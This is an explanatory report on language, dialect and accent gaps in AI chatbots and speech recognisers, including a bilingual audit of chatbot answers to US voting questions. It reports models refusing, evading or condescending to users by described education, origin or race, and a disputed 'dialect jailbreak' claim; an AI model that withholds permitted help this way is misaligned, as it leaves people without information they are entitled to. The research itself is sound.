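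Companies usually charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once. Roy and colleagues calculate that a model with room for 128,000 tokens can hold only as much Yoruba as takes up about 54,000 tokens in English. That is still around 2,000 news sentences, far more than a question about voting by mail requires. The extra charge for their short Yoruba texts was 18 US cents per thousand requests. Token counts matter more to an office that processes long documents or runs a small model on its own computers, where every extra token takes time and memory.

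### Do extra tokens make answers worse?

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models' scores on five exam subjects in 16 African languages, with English and French as baselines. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, languages with more tokens per word tended to have lower scores. The link was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a score 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower.

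However, languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, and Lundin and colleagues did not separate the two. Da Silva and Eicher tried to. They found a correlation of 0.455 between a language's token count and its gap, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 8 times in 100. When they held resource class constant, the correlation fell to 0.100, close to zero. Whether a language used a non-Latin script had no correlation with its gap.

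This result is inconclusive. Sixteen languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect of token count, and Da Silva and Eicher counted tokens with one older OpenAI tokeniser instead of each model's own, which could hide a real link.

In another check, they supplied only the paragraphs linked to each question for a sample of 40 articles. If the gap came from the model having to read a longer sequence, the shorter texts should have narrowed it. Instead it grew from 0.118 to 0.146, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. Broken-up words could still be harder for a model to interpret, and testing that would require models trained on the same text with different tokenisers.

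### Training after the first stage

Developers also train a model on human feedback. People write good answers or rate the model's attempts, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety training works similarly, using examples of requests the model should refuse or handle carefully.

If most of these examples are in English, a model gets little correction in Hausa or Hmong. It might then write awkwardly or apply its safety rules unevenly in those languages, even if it had plenty of text in them to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but companies mostly keep the data private, so outsiders can't establish how much of it is in English or how much the mix of languages affects performance.

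Later training may raise a model's scores without improving its service in other languages. In the tests by Skorobogat and colleagues, models with a reasoning step did far better on the translated maths competition than the same models without one, but users often rated their answers no higher. This is weak evidence about language training in particular, because user ratings reflect much besides language.

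### Working through English

A model can use in one language what it learned in another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. This is probably why models trained largely on English text can score nearly as well in Korean as in English. Models often use English as an intermediate language. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models almost always wrote out their reasoning in English, even when they answered in the user's language. But written reasoning is not a full record of a model's internal calculations, so it doesn't prove that a model works in English throughout.

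Users can also tell a model to translate their question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Beibitkhan tested this instruction with prompts written in Kazakh or Mongolian. The two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, gained 2.2 percentage points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. The five models trained mainly on English lost 1.1 and 0.7 points. Beibitkhan thinks these models probably already draw on English internally, so the instruction adds nothing. That fits the scores, but the study did not examine the models' internal workings.

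The gains are small for such a short test, and a language model graded it. The detour also made answers about 40 percent shorter, although their completeness scores barely changed. Even with the detour, Aya Expanse reached only 20.0 percent in Kazakh and stayed below 5 percent in Mongolian.

Working in English can't fix a model's misunderstanding of the original question. Da Silva and Eicher found a loss even though the models answered English questions in English. A Quechua speaker's question could lose its meaning in the first translation, before the model starts reasoning. Translating into English is therefore most promising when a model can translate the language reasonably well but reasons better in English.

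### Knowing local institutions

Better general scores don't always mean better knowledge of a country's institutions. Exams such as MMLU cover academic subjects that English text also covers in depth, so transfer from English can raise a model's score in Yoruba without any new Yoruba text. The model can't learn a registration rule this way if the rule appears only in local sources missing from its training data.

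Skorobogat and colleagues sorted by hand the errors that one open-weight Qwen model made on INCLUDE, the exam-style test of regional knowledge. In Bengali, over 96 percent of the errors came from gaps in knowledge rather than misreading the question or the options. A model with better Bengali but no new facts would still get such questions wrong.

English sources leave out a great deal. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, examined more than 5.4 million research articles cited on Wikipedia and found that the non-English editions cite 2.3 million that the English edition does not. Research articles differ greatly from election rules, but there is little reason to expect English text to cover a province's voting procedures any better.

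Minority-language speakers often face a different problem, because the rules are well documented in their country's dominant language. Chatbots that answered questions about voting by mail much better in English than in Spanish evidently had access to the facts but failed to carry some of them over into their Spanish answers. More Spanish text about American elections might help, and so might a web search that reliably finds the official English page.

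The gap between languages may be wider for recent information. In da Silva and Eicher's experiment, it was 0.076 for articles published before a model's training data ended and 0.086 for newer ones, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. If the difference is real, one explanation is that models partly make up for weak reading in a language with information from their training data, which they can't do for recent changes such as a deadline that moved last month.

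## Do speakers of minority dialects and accents get worse service in English?

Speakers of minority dialects and accents usually get worse service when they talk to AI systems. Nine speech recognisers tested in 2026 all made more mistakes with Black Americans than with any other ethnic group, and two leading voice assistants answered fewer questions correctly when the voice had a Spanish or Mandarin accent. The evidence on writing is less clear. Language models judge writers of African American English more harshly than people who write the same thing in standard English, but researchers have rarely checked whether these users also get worse answers. None of these studies tested questions about voting.

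### The same message in two dialects

Linguists have long used the matched-guise method to study prejudice against ways of speaking. Listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker's character. Because the content is the same, differences in the ratings reflect attitudes to the way of speaking.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They put tweets in African American English, and the same messages in standard English, into sentences such as "A person who says [tweet] is", and compared which traits the models were likely to add. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were more likely to link African American English than standard English to negative traits such as "dirty" and "lazy". Using larger models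 or training them on human feedback did little to reduce this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that the same models described African Americans fairly positively when the researchers mentioned race outright. That contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

Kondapally and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three newer models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version that a paid worker had written. The models scored every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

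When the models scored each tweet alone, the standard English version did better on almost every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. The effect size is the average difference within a pair divided by the spread of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect size was 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate the tweet was, depending on the model, and below 0.2 for determination.

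The gap grew when the models saw both tweets together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52 percent on average, and determination was the only trait without a sizeable gap. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits, but some other versions of Llama showed smaller ones in this setting. Software that ranks people or messages makes this kind of comparison, for example when it decides which job applications a recruiter sees first.

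Kondapally and colleagues then told the models which dialect each tweet was in. When the models compared tweets side by side, the labels widened the gap further in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. When the models scored each tweet alone, the labels changed little, and the gap narrowed in two of the three models. The side-by-side result may be compatible with Hofmann's findings, though Kondapally and colleagues present it as contradicting them. Hofmann's team named a racial group, which developers train models not to insult, whereas Kondapally's team named a dialect. Many people wrongly regard that dialect as bad English, and a model may have picked up this view without any training to suppress it.

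Some of the gap may come from formality. A paid worker who rewrites a tweet will probably write more carefully than the person who posted it, and a model could reasonably score careful prose as more articulate. The lower scores for intelligence are harder to explain this way.

### Continuing or correcting a user's text

A model that drafts or edits text also has to choose a dialect. Researchers at York University in Canada and other institutions tested this choice in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). They collected 17,479 tweets in African American English, had a language model write standard English versions, and split each text into an opening and a continuation. Six open-weight models then chose between the two continuations of an opening. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

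Over the whole collection, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9 percent of the time after an opening in African American English. Google's Gemma 3 was an exception, matching the dialect 63.4 percent of the time, but only 42.9 percent of the time on a smaller set of tweets held back for a later test. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for standard English in every model.

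The title overstates the evidence, because the researchers measured which continuation a model preferred and did not observe models rewriting people's own text. If the preference carries over to editing, a resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter to her city council may get back a letter that no longer sounds like her. Some people would want that. But the researchers cite earlier studies in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses the dialect.

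Dialect also affected how the models labelled a post's tone. Depending on the model, between 13 and 48 percent of posts got a different label (positive, negative or neutral) in standard English than in African American English. These figures cover only posts whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back, which removes most translation errors. The two models with the highest rates often gave different labels even to two African American English versions of the same post, so part of their inconsistency comes from general unreliability. Moderation software relies on similar judgements of tone.

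Training may be part of the cause. African American English is very rare in the text developers collect, and later stages of training may push models further away from it. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers in place of human raters. Haq and Saldías cite a 2025 study by Joel Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4 percent less accurate on African American English and steered conversations towards standard English. A language model trained on such scores could learn to avoid the dialect even if no one intended it.

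Researchers have had partial success in reducing the bias. The York University team adjusted the models' internal activity as they ran, which raised the share of dialect-matched choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50 and 66 percent. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further to score both versions of a tweet alike, which reduced the gap for some traits but widened it for others.

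### Does dialect change the answer?

Haq and Saldías came closer to testing service. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics and asked for a one-sentence completion of each. In some versions the user wrote in standard English and introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user gave no personal description and wrote the request in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

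Qwen always answered, but Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. Nearly all of the 1,743 failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and 38 were outright refusals. The user who said he was Black got 630 evasions in about 2,200 requests, while the user who wrote in African American English got 116.

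Haq and Saldías call this drop a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets past the model's safety training, but the users' self-descriptions probably caused most of the evasions, since leaving them out removed most of the problem in either dialect. In their counts, the user who wrote in standard English and gave no description got 95 evasions, slightly fewer than the one who wrote in African American English. The users who described themselves as white or Singaporean got about 850 between them.

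Dialect made little difference to the answers on average. Answers to users who did not describe themselves were slightly closer to the Wikipedia text and more negative than answers to users who did, by about 0.02 on scales from 0 to 1. Some were also more informative. For example, when the topic was the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., self-described Black and Singaporean users mostly got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while the answers to the two dialect requests mentioned his corruption conviction.

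The experiment was narrow. The dialect appeared in only one sentence of instructions, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model but not from native speakers. The political prompts were fragments of encyclopaedia articles on subjects such as anarchism. A Black Texan who types a whole question about voter identification in African American English might get a better or worse answer.

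### Word errors in speech

Mistakes in speech recognition are easier to count, because the word error rate divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured this rate for five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, according to Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition).

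Recording conditions may explain part of such gaps. If researchers recorded Black speakers in noisier rooms or with worse microphones, the software would do worse for reasons unrelated to dialect. Scott and colleagues note that a 2024 study identified audio quality as a confounding factor and that recordings in a major public collection of African American speech vary in quality.

Their own test reduces this problem by using recordings from one region, the Pacific Northwest, made under the same conditions, with speakers reading words from a list. Across four commercial systems, the average word error rate was 15 percent for white speakers, 20 percent for Black speakers, 21 percent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 percent for Chicano speakers. The difference between Black and white speakers is much smaller than the 16 points in Koenecke's study, which fits the objection,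 but there is still a gap.

Reading from a list also removes differences in grammar and word choice, which could have narrowed the gap. Scott and colleagues traced many of the remaining errors to vowels, as when software writes "pin" for "pen". The test had only four speakers per group and used 2022 systems. The gap ranged from 10 points at Apple and Google to none at IBM.

### The recognisers of 2026

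Newer speech recognisers pass the sound to a language model, which writes the transcript. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this widens the racial gap, since these models learned mostly from standard written English. It tested nine open-weight recognisers of older and newer designs on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences.

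Black speakers had the highest word error rate with all nine recognisers. The table gives the rates, in percent, for five of them. The last three listed use a language model.

| Recogniser | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (Meta) | 26.3 | 41.6 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 27.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 (OpenAI) | 9.4 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| Granite-Speech-8B (IBM) | 7.6 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
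| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (Nvidia) | 4.9 | 11.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba) | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The language models did not clearly make matters worse. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine recognisers, but that rate was still three times its rate for white speakers. In a 100-word voicemail, that means eight or nine mistakes instead of three. Whisper-large-v3 was the only recogniser whose gap between Black and white speakers was small enough to be due to chance, yet it made more mistakes with Black speakers than Qwen did. An election office that chose its software only by the size of the gap could therefore serve Black callers worse.

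Everyone in this test read the same sentences, so vocabulary can't explain the differences, but people recorded themselves on mobile phones and recording quality may vary between groups. The error rates are also not adjusted for sex, and the recognisers made 1.3 to 2.4 times as many mistakes with men as with women. If the Black participants included a larger share of men, that would account for part of the gap. Ginjala and colleagues tested only read speech, which leaves out the pauses, restarts and dialect grammar of a real phone call.

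Foreign and regional accents raise error rates as well. On a second collection of read sentences, all nine recognisers made the most errors with Indian and African accents. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0 percent for Indian accents and 7.5 percent for US ones. It made more errors with Indian accents than two smaller versions of Whisper, and half of its errors were words the speaker never said. It once turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A reader would notice garbled text, but nothing in a fluent sentence like this shows that it is wrong.

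Silence in a recording can widen the gap in accuracy between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the smallest Whisper model's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. The recognisers that use a language model invented far fewer words for Indian-accented speakers.

### Asking questions aloud

Voice assistants can sometimes answer correctly despite mishearing a word, so a recogniser's error rate doesn't directly show how often their answers are wrong. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested the answers by giving two live voice models 120 short texts, each with a comprehension question, read aloud by 24 synthetic voices of different ages, sexes and accents.

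| Accent | OpenAI gpt-realtime-2 | Google gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 5.7 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 4.8 for Google's, which means nearly twice as many wrong answers from each.

One Google speech generator produced all the voices, and Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect how it imitates accents. They argue that the OpenAI result makes this less likely, but a badly imitated accent could confuse both companies' models. They also remade any clip that software could not transcribe accurately, which may have made the accents easier to follow than real ones. The measured gap could therefore be too large or too small, and only recordings of real speakers would settle which.

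### How people cope with the errors

Error rates don't measure the work people do to cope with errors. For *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), Liang and Wassink, who also worked on the Pacific Northwest study, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast between 2023 and 2025. When voice technology failed to understand them, 82.8 percent repeated themselves, 26.5 percent imitated the assistant's way of speaking and 21.9 percent asked someone else to operate the device. In addition, 49.8 percent said they stopped using it.

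In Atlanta, 58.1 percent of participants said they changed how they spoke. A Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." A Navajo speaker in Tucson said her first thought was always that she was doing something wrong, and a participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Across the sample, 53.5 percent reported feeling excluded on cultural, ethnic or racial grounds. The figure was 72 percent in Tucson, where most participants were Native American.

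Liang and Wassink recruited people through flyers, advertisements and personal contacts, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part, so the study's percentages don't describe all speakers of these dialects. The accounts do show how an office that judges its phone system by its transcripts would overrate it. A caller who switches to a "white voice" leaves a clean transcript, and one who hangs up may leave none.

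Three quarters of the participants (75.5 percent) said they would give recordings of their voices to help improve the technology.

### When the model knows something about the user

A chatbot's answers may also depend on what it knows about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some from a science exam and others about common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin, and the study compared the answers with those to the same questions without a biography.

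The study appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested models from 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B. On the misconception questions, all three were less accurate for users with little education and for users whose biography was in non-native English. Accuracy dropped most for users with both traits.

The effects varied across models, and some were large. Claude answered 95.6 percent of the science questions correctly when given no user biography, about 92 percent when the user was an American with little schooling, and about 80 percent when the user was an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4 fell only from about 96 percent to between 93 and 94 percent for less educated users, wherever they came from. Llama 3 did better on the misconception questions for some less educated Iranian users than with no biography.

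Claude declined 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no biography. The refusal rates for GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not rise, although MIT News (2026), the university's own news service, attributes the higher refusals to the models in general. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 percent of the refusals to less educated users. Claude answered one question about nuclear bombs when it had no biography, but when the biography described a Russian villager, it said it would rather talk about fishing or folk music.

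The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. The villager introduces himself with "I speak English but not fancy, yes?", which is not how most people begin a question. Some replies also read as if Claude was playing the villager. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Mistaking a biography for a role to play leads to wrong answers, but it is a different fault from withholding facts from users who seem uneducated. The design has become more realistic in one respect, because some chatbots now store details about their users and use them in later conversations.

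No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. Gemma's evasive answers to a user who said he was Black suggest that self-descriptions still affect at least one newer model. A related study, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), tested whether requests in weaker English get weaker answers. It took real requests that Chinese users had typed to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency. Another model graded the answers of 34 open-weight models from 1 to 5, using a good translation of the original request to judge what the user had wanted.

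The user's fluency had a modest effect on the quality of answers. Each step up a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, raised quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but their answers tended to mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary, which is a disadvantage for people who use a chatbot to make up for limited English.

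The grades are only a rough guide, since their correlation with human ratings is 0.55. One graded aspect, "content", measures how fully a request develops its ideas, and a vague request would get a worse answer whoever wrote it. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still went with better answers, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones.

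## What do chatbots tell voters who ask in Spanish?

Chatbots usually get the main point of a voting question right in Spanish, but they omit information the voter needs more often than they do in English, and more of their answers are outdated or wrong. The best evidence comes from an audit by de la Fuente and colleagues for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that works against extremism and authoritarianism. Across six chatbots, 71 percent of answers to ordinary voting questions were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. A gap this wide is surprising because the strongest models now do almost equally well on exam questions in the two languages.

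### How the audit worked

The researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten states: Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Fifteen were ordinary questions, such as whether a voter needs identification and what happens if she forgets it. Seven of these covered the same topics in every state, and the other eight covered the state's own rules or recent changes to them. Current and former election officials advised on what voters ask. The remaining five were leading questions that assumed a false or misleading claim, such as "Why is Michigan against cleaning its voter rolls?"

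In June 2026 the researchers put each question once in English and once in Spanish to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. They used the default free version of each, turned on web search and set the user's location to the state in question. This produced 2,400 answers, 1,800 of them to ordinary questions.

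To grade the ordinary answers, the researchers first compiled reference answers from the websites of secretaries of state, who run elections in many states, and of other election offices. They also checked news reports on court cases and new laws. Each reference answer contained everything they considered essential, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes.

An answer got the top grade if it was current, accurate and complete for the question. The second grade was for omissions and unclear answers that could cause a voter trouble, such as a rejected ballot. Two more grades covered outdated answers and wrong answers. A language model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then graded every answer by hand. They also reread 300 answers side by side, choosing the questions on which the English and Spanish grades differed most. Without this check, a grader who was slightly stricter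 in Spanish could have created a gap by accident.

### Most of the gap is missing information

Out of every 100 answers in Spanish, 55 were complete, compared with 71 in English. About 27 were incomplete or unclear, compared with about 17 in English, and 18 were outdated or wrong, compared with 12. Spanish speakers got 23 percent fewer complete answers. Incomplete or unclear answers accounted for about 10 points of the 16-point gap, and outdated or wrong answers for the other 6.

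The Spanish answers often left out information the voter had more or less asked for. Some explained a procedure without giving its deadline. Others listed only some of the accepted forms of identification, or didn't mention that a voter without identification could cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm the voter's eligibility. Literal translation added to the confusion, for instance by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

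When asked in Spanish about voting by mail, the chatbots gave complete answers only 25 times out of 60, a rate 35 percentage points lower than in English. Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer only for Arizona, and DeepSeek only for Colorado and Michigan. But the other four models gave only 22 complete answers out of 40, so the two weakest models don't fully explain the low total.

States with good answers in English did not always have good answers in Spanish. Pennsylvania had the highest share of complete answers in English, 82 percent, but only 57 percent of its Spanish answers were complete. Minnesota had the widest gap, with 77 percent complete in English and 50 percent in Spanish. The researchers found no strong link between the quality of the Spanish answers and the share of a state's population that speaks Spanish.

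The table gives the percentage of ordinary answers that were accurate and complete, by model.

| Model | English | Spanish | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89 | 82 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84 | about 63 | about 21 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 | 23 |

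De la Fuente and colleagues report only that Gemini fell by more than 20 points. The Spanish figure here is calculated from that drop and the overall average.

GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other models did in English, so for many voters the choice of chatbot probably matters more than the choice of language. English results can be a poor guide to which chatbot to use in Spanish. Gemini was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 in English but about 19 points behind it in Spanish.

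The better answers also cost more to produce. Through the developers' paid interfaces, the average answer cost 17.5 US cents from GPT-5.5 and 1.7 cents from DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that people without a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance. That may be true, but they tested only default free versions, including GPT-5.5, and did not measure what subscribers get.

### What one wrong rule can cost

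In Arizona, a small error in answering a question about ballot signatures can lose someone their vote. Around 80 percent of the state's voters use mail ballots, according to AZCIR's *Can it take several days to cure problem signatures on Arizona ballots* (2024), a local newsroom's fact check. Election staff compare the signature on each ballot with the one on file. If the two don't match, they contact the voter, who can "cure" the signature by confirming that it is hers. If she doesn't do so in time, they reject the ballot.

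The deadline used to be five business days after any election that included a federal office. The Arizona Legislature (2024) changed it to the fifth calendar day for federal elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026. A law signed in February 2026 restores the five business days from 2027, according to Votebeat's *Arizona primary to move up 2 weeks under bipartisan legislation* (2026). The correct deadline for the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026 was therefore Sunday 8 November. Under the old rule it would have been Tuesday 10 November.

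Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline, and 7 of the 12 answers to this question were outdated or wrong. A voter who learned of the problem on Friday and trusted one of these answers might wait until Monday to deal with it, which would be too late. The models could easily pick up the old rule because it was correct until 2024 and will be correct again in 2027.

The voter has another chance to learn the real date. Before the July primary, the Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Voters Have Until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26* (2026) gave the exact hour and described the link that counties text to affected voters so they can confirm their identity. A chatbot's wrong answer harms her only if she relies on it and puts off responding to the text. English speakers face the same risk. There were six answers in each language and seven were bad, so at least one bad answer was in English.

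Other errors made voting look harder than it is. Minnesota used to require the witness to an absentee ballot to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since 2024 any adult US citizen can serve. Models often gave the old rule, which could persuade a voter with no such witness that she can't vote by mail. In at least one language, each of the six models also gave the outdated advice that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could disqualify a Pennsylvania mail ballot, though a court had ruled in 2025 that it could not.

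A few errors could lead a voter to miss the election or break the law. Two of Muse Spark's answers gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. Several models suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, but doing so is a crime in some states under certain conditions.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Utah asks mail voters to write four identifying digits on the ballot, but in 2026 a ballot without them can still be counted if the voter's signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail in Utah, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. Voters who are new to the system are the least likely to know that a rule exists, and so the least able to ask about it.

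### Spanish answers came with fewer links

One possible reason for the omissions is that the models searched the web less often when asked in Spanish. A model that gave no citations probably did not search. Only a third of the uncited answers to ordinary questions were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

About 3 percent of English answers to the leading questions had no link, compared with one in six Spanish answers. The pattern held for every model except Muse Spark. English answers also referred users to official sources more often, 81 percent of the time against 69 percent in Spanish. If Spanish answers to the ordinary questions also lacked links more often, missing searches would explain part of the gap in completeness, but de la Fuente and colleagues give that breakdown only for the leading questions.

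The researchers' explanation is that the models had the knowledge and left it out of their Spanish answers, which fits the better English answers. But a model that searches only when asked in English would produce the same result. In the first case, developers would have to train models to write fuller Spanish answers, and in the second, they would have to make the search step more reliable. The researchers recorded whether a search took place for five of the six models, so their data could probably distinguish between the two explanations.

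Among answers that cited sources, neither the number nor the type of sources was clearly linked to accuracy. GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations in its answers to ordinary questions, 95 percent of them to government sites. Gemini, the second most accurate model, gave 2,648 citations, 38 percent of them to government sites. The mix of sources was much the same in both languages.

Even a correct answer can be incomplete, so it matters whether the chatbot links to the election office. An English speaker can often follow that link to find the rest, but a Spanish speaker who gets no link has to find the page herself.

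### False claims met almost the same resistance

The results were very different for leading questions. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Muse Spark did better in Spanish, rejecting 82 percent of the claims, compared with 76 percent in English.

A language model graded these answers, so a difference of two points is too small to mean much. Analysts checked the grades on 5 percent of the answers and judged between 92 and 100 percent of those grades correct. Some of the grading rules were also debatable. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 how many noncitizens vote undetected in Ohio, it estimated "roughly 0–20" in a typical major election, while also citing a real state audit and denying that there were hundreds. Under the grading rules, this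 counted as endorsing the false claim and adding a new falsehood, since nobody can count undetected votes.

Much of the contrast probably comes from what each kind of question requires. To reject a claim, a model only has to state clearly that it is false, and it gets credit for that even without details or a link. To answer a question about procedure, it has to include every step and exception that matters, so many more details can be lost between languages. The most familiar claims have also had years of news coverage and fact checks. The models did less well on vaguer subjects such as ballot harvesting, the practice of collecting and returning other people's ballots. On one question about it in North Carolina, five of the six models failed to reject the claim, whatever the language.

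A separate test by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, supports the reassuring part of this finding. Lawrence Norden, its vice president for elections, describes the test in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The testers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and kept pressing, and every chatbot disputed every theory. This partly addresses a weakness of the bilingual audit, where each conversation ended after one reply, but nobody appears to have repeated the longer conversations in Spanish.

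Spanish answers introduced new false claims about twice as often as English ones, but only about 2 percent of all answers did so, mostly those from DeepSeek and Sonnet.

### How firm is the 16-point gap?

The researchers asked each question only once, and chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so the results for individual models are uncertain. GPT-5.5's drop from 89 to 82 percent is a difference of 11 answers out of 150, which might be smaller or larger in a second run. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap, because all six models did worse in Spanish and the total drop was about 145 answers out of 900.

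Real users may see different answers from those in the audit. The researchers queried five of the models through developer interfaces, which can lack the election safeguards of the public apps. They typed the questions to Meta's chatbot by hand, so its results are not strictly comparable. Every conversation also began with no history, while real chatbots may remember things about a user. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how much this changes election answers, but they told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). A chatbot that remembers that its user lives in Tucson and prefers Spanish could do better or worse than the audit suggests.

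The choice of states affects the overall scores more than it affects the comparison between languages. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the share of outdated answers is probably higher than it would be for the whole country. Timing may also have made a difference, since Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged to work with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information, and improvements from that work may have come after June.

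The comparison has a small flaw. One of the published Ohio questions, about how a citizen abroad can prove he is eligible to register, names the state in English but not in Spanish. A model could still have used the location setting to identify the state, and even if all six Spanish answers failed because of the omission, they would account for less than one point of the gap.

The audit's figures also have minor inconsistencies. One passage gives the gap as 14 points instead of 16, and another gives the difference in rejected claims as one point instead of two. DeepSeek's English score appears as both 63 and 64 percent, and the printed list for Texas has 14 ordinary questions instead of 15. For the gap, 16 points is the safer number because 71 and 55 percent appear repeatedly and the model scores are consistent with them.

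A larger limitation is that the researchers tested only English and Spanish. They expect similar problems in other languages, which is reasonable because Spanish is among the best-resourced languages. But no comparable figures exist for voters who ask in Vietnamese or Hmong.

### English answers are an uneven baseline

Other American audits from 2026 show how much error rates depend on the questions asked and what counts as an error. States United, a nonprofit that works on election issues, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on common voter questions. In autumn 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a factual error. The researchers found no factual errors in 402 answers from early 2026, which covered three states.

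Many of those answers were still of little use to a voter. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4 percent of its answers, and 88.9 percent of its lists of candidates for governor left someone out. Partway through the study, Google began replacing its summaries of election topics with plain lists of links, which removed both the explanations and the risk of mistakes in them. The language gap that de la Fuente and colleagues found was mostly this kind of incompleteness, which an audit of factual errors alone would have missed.

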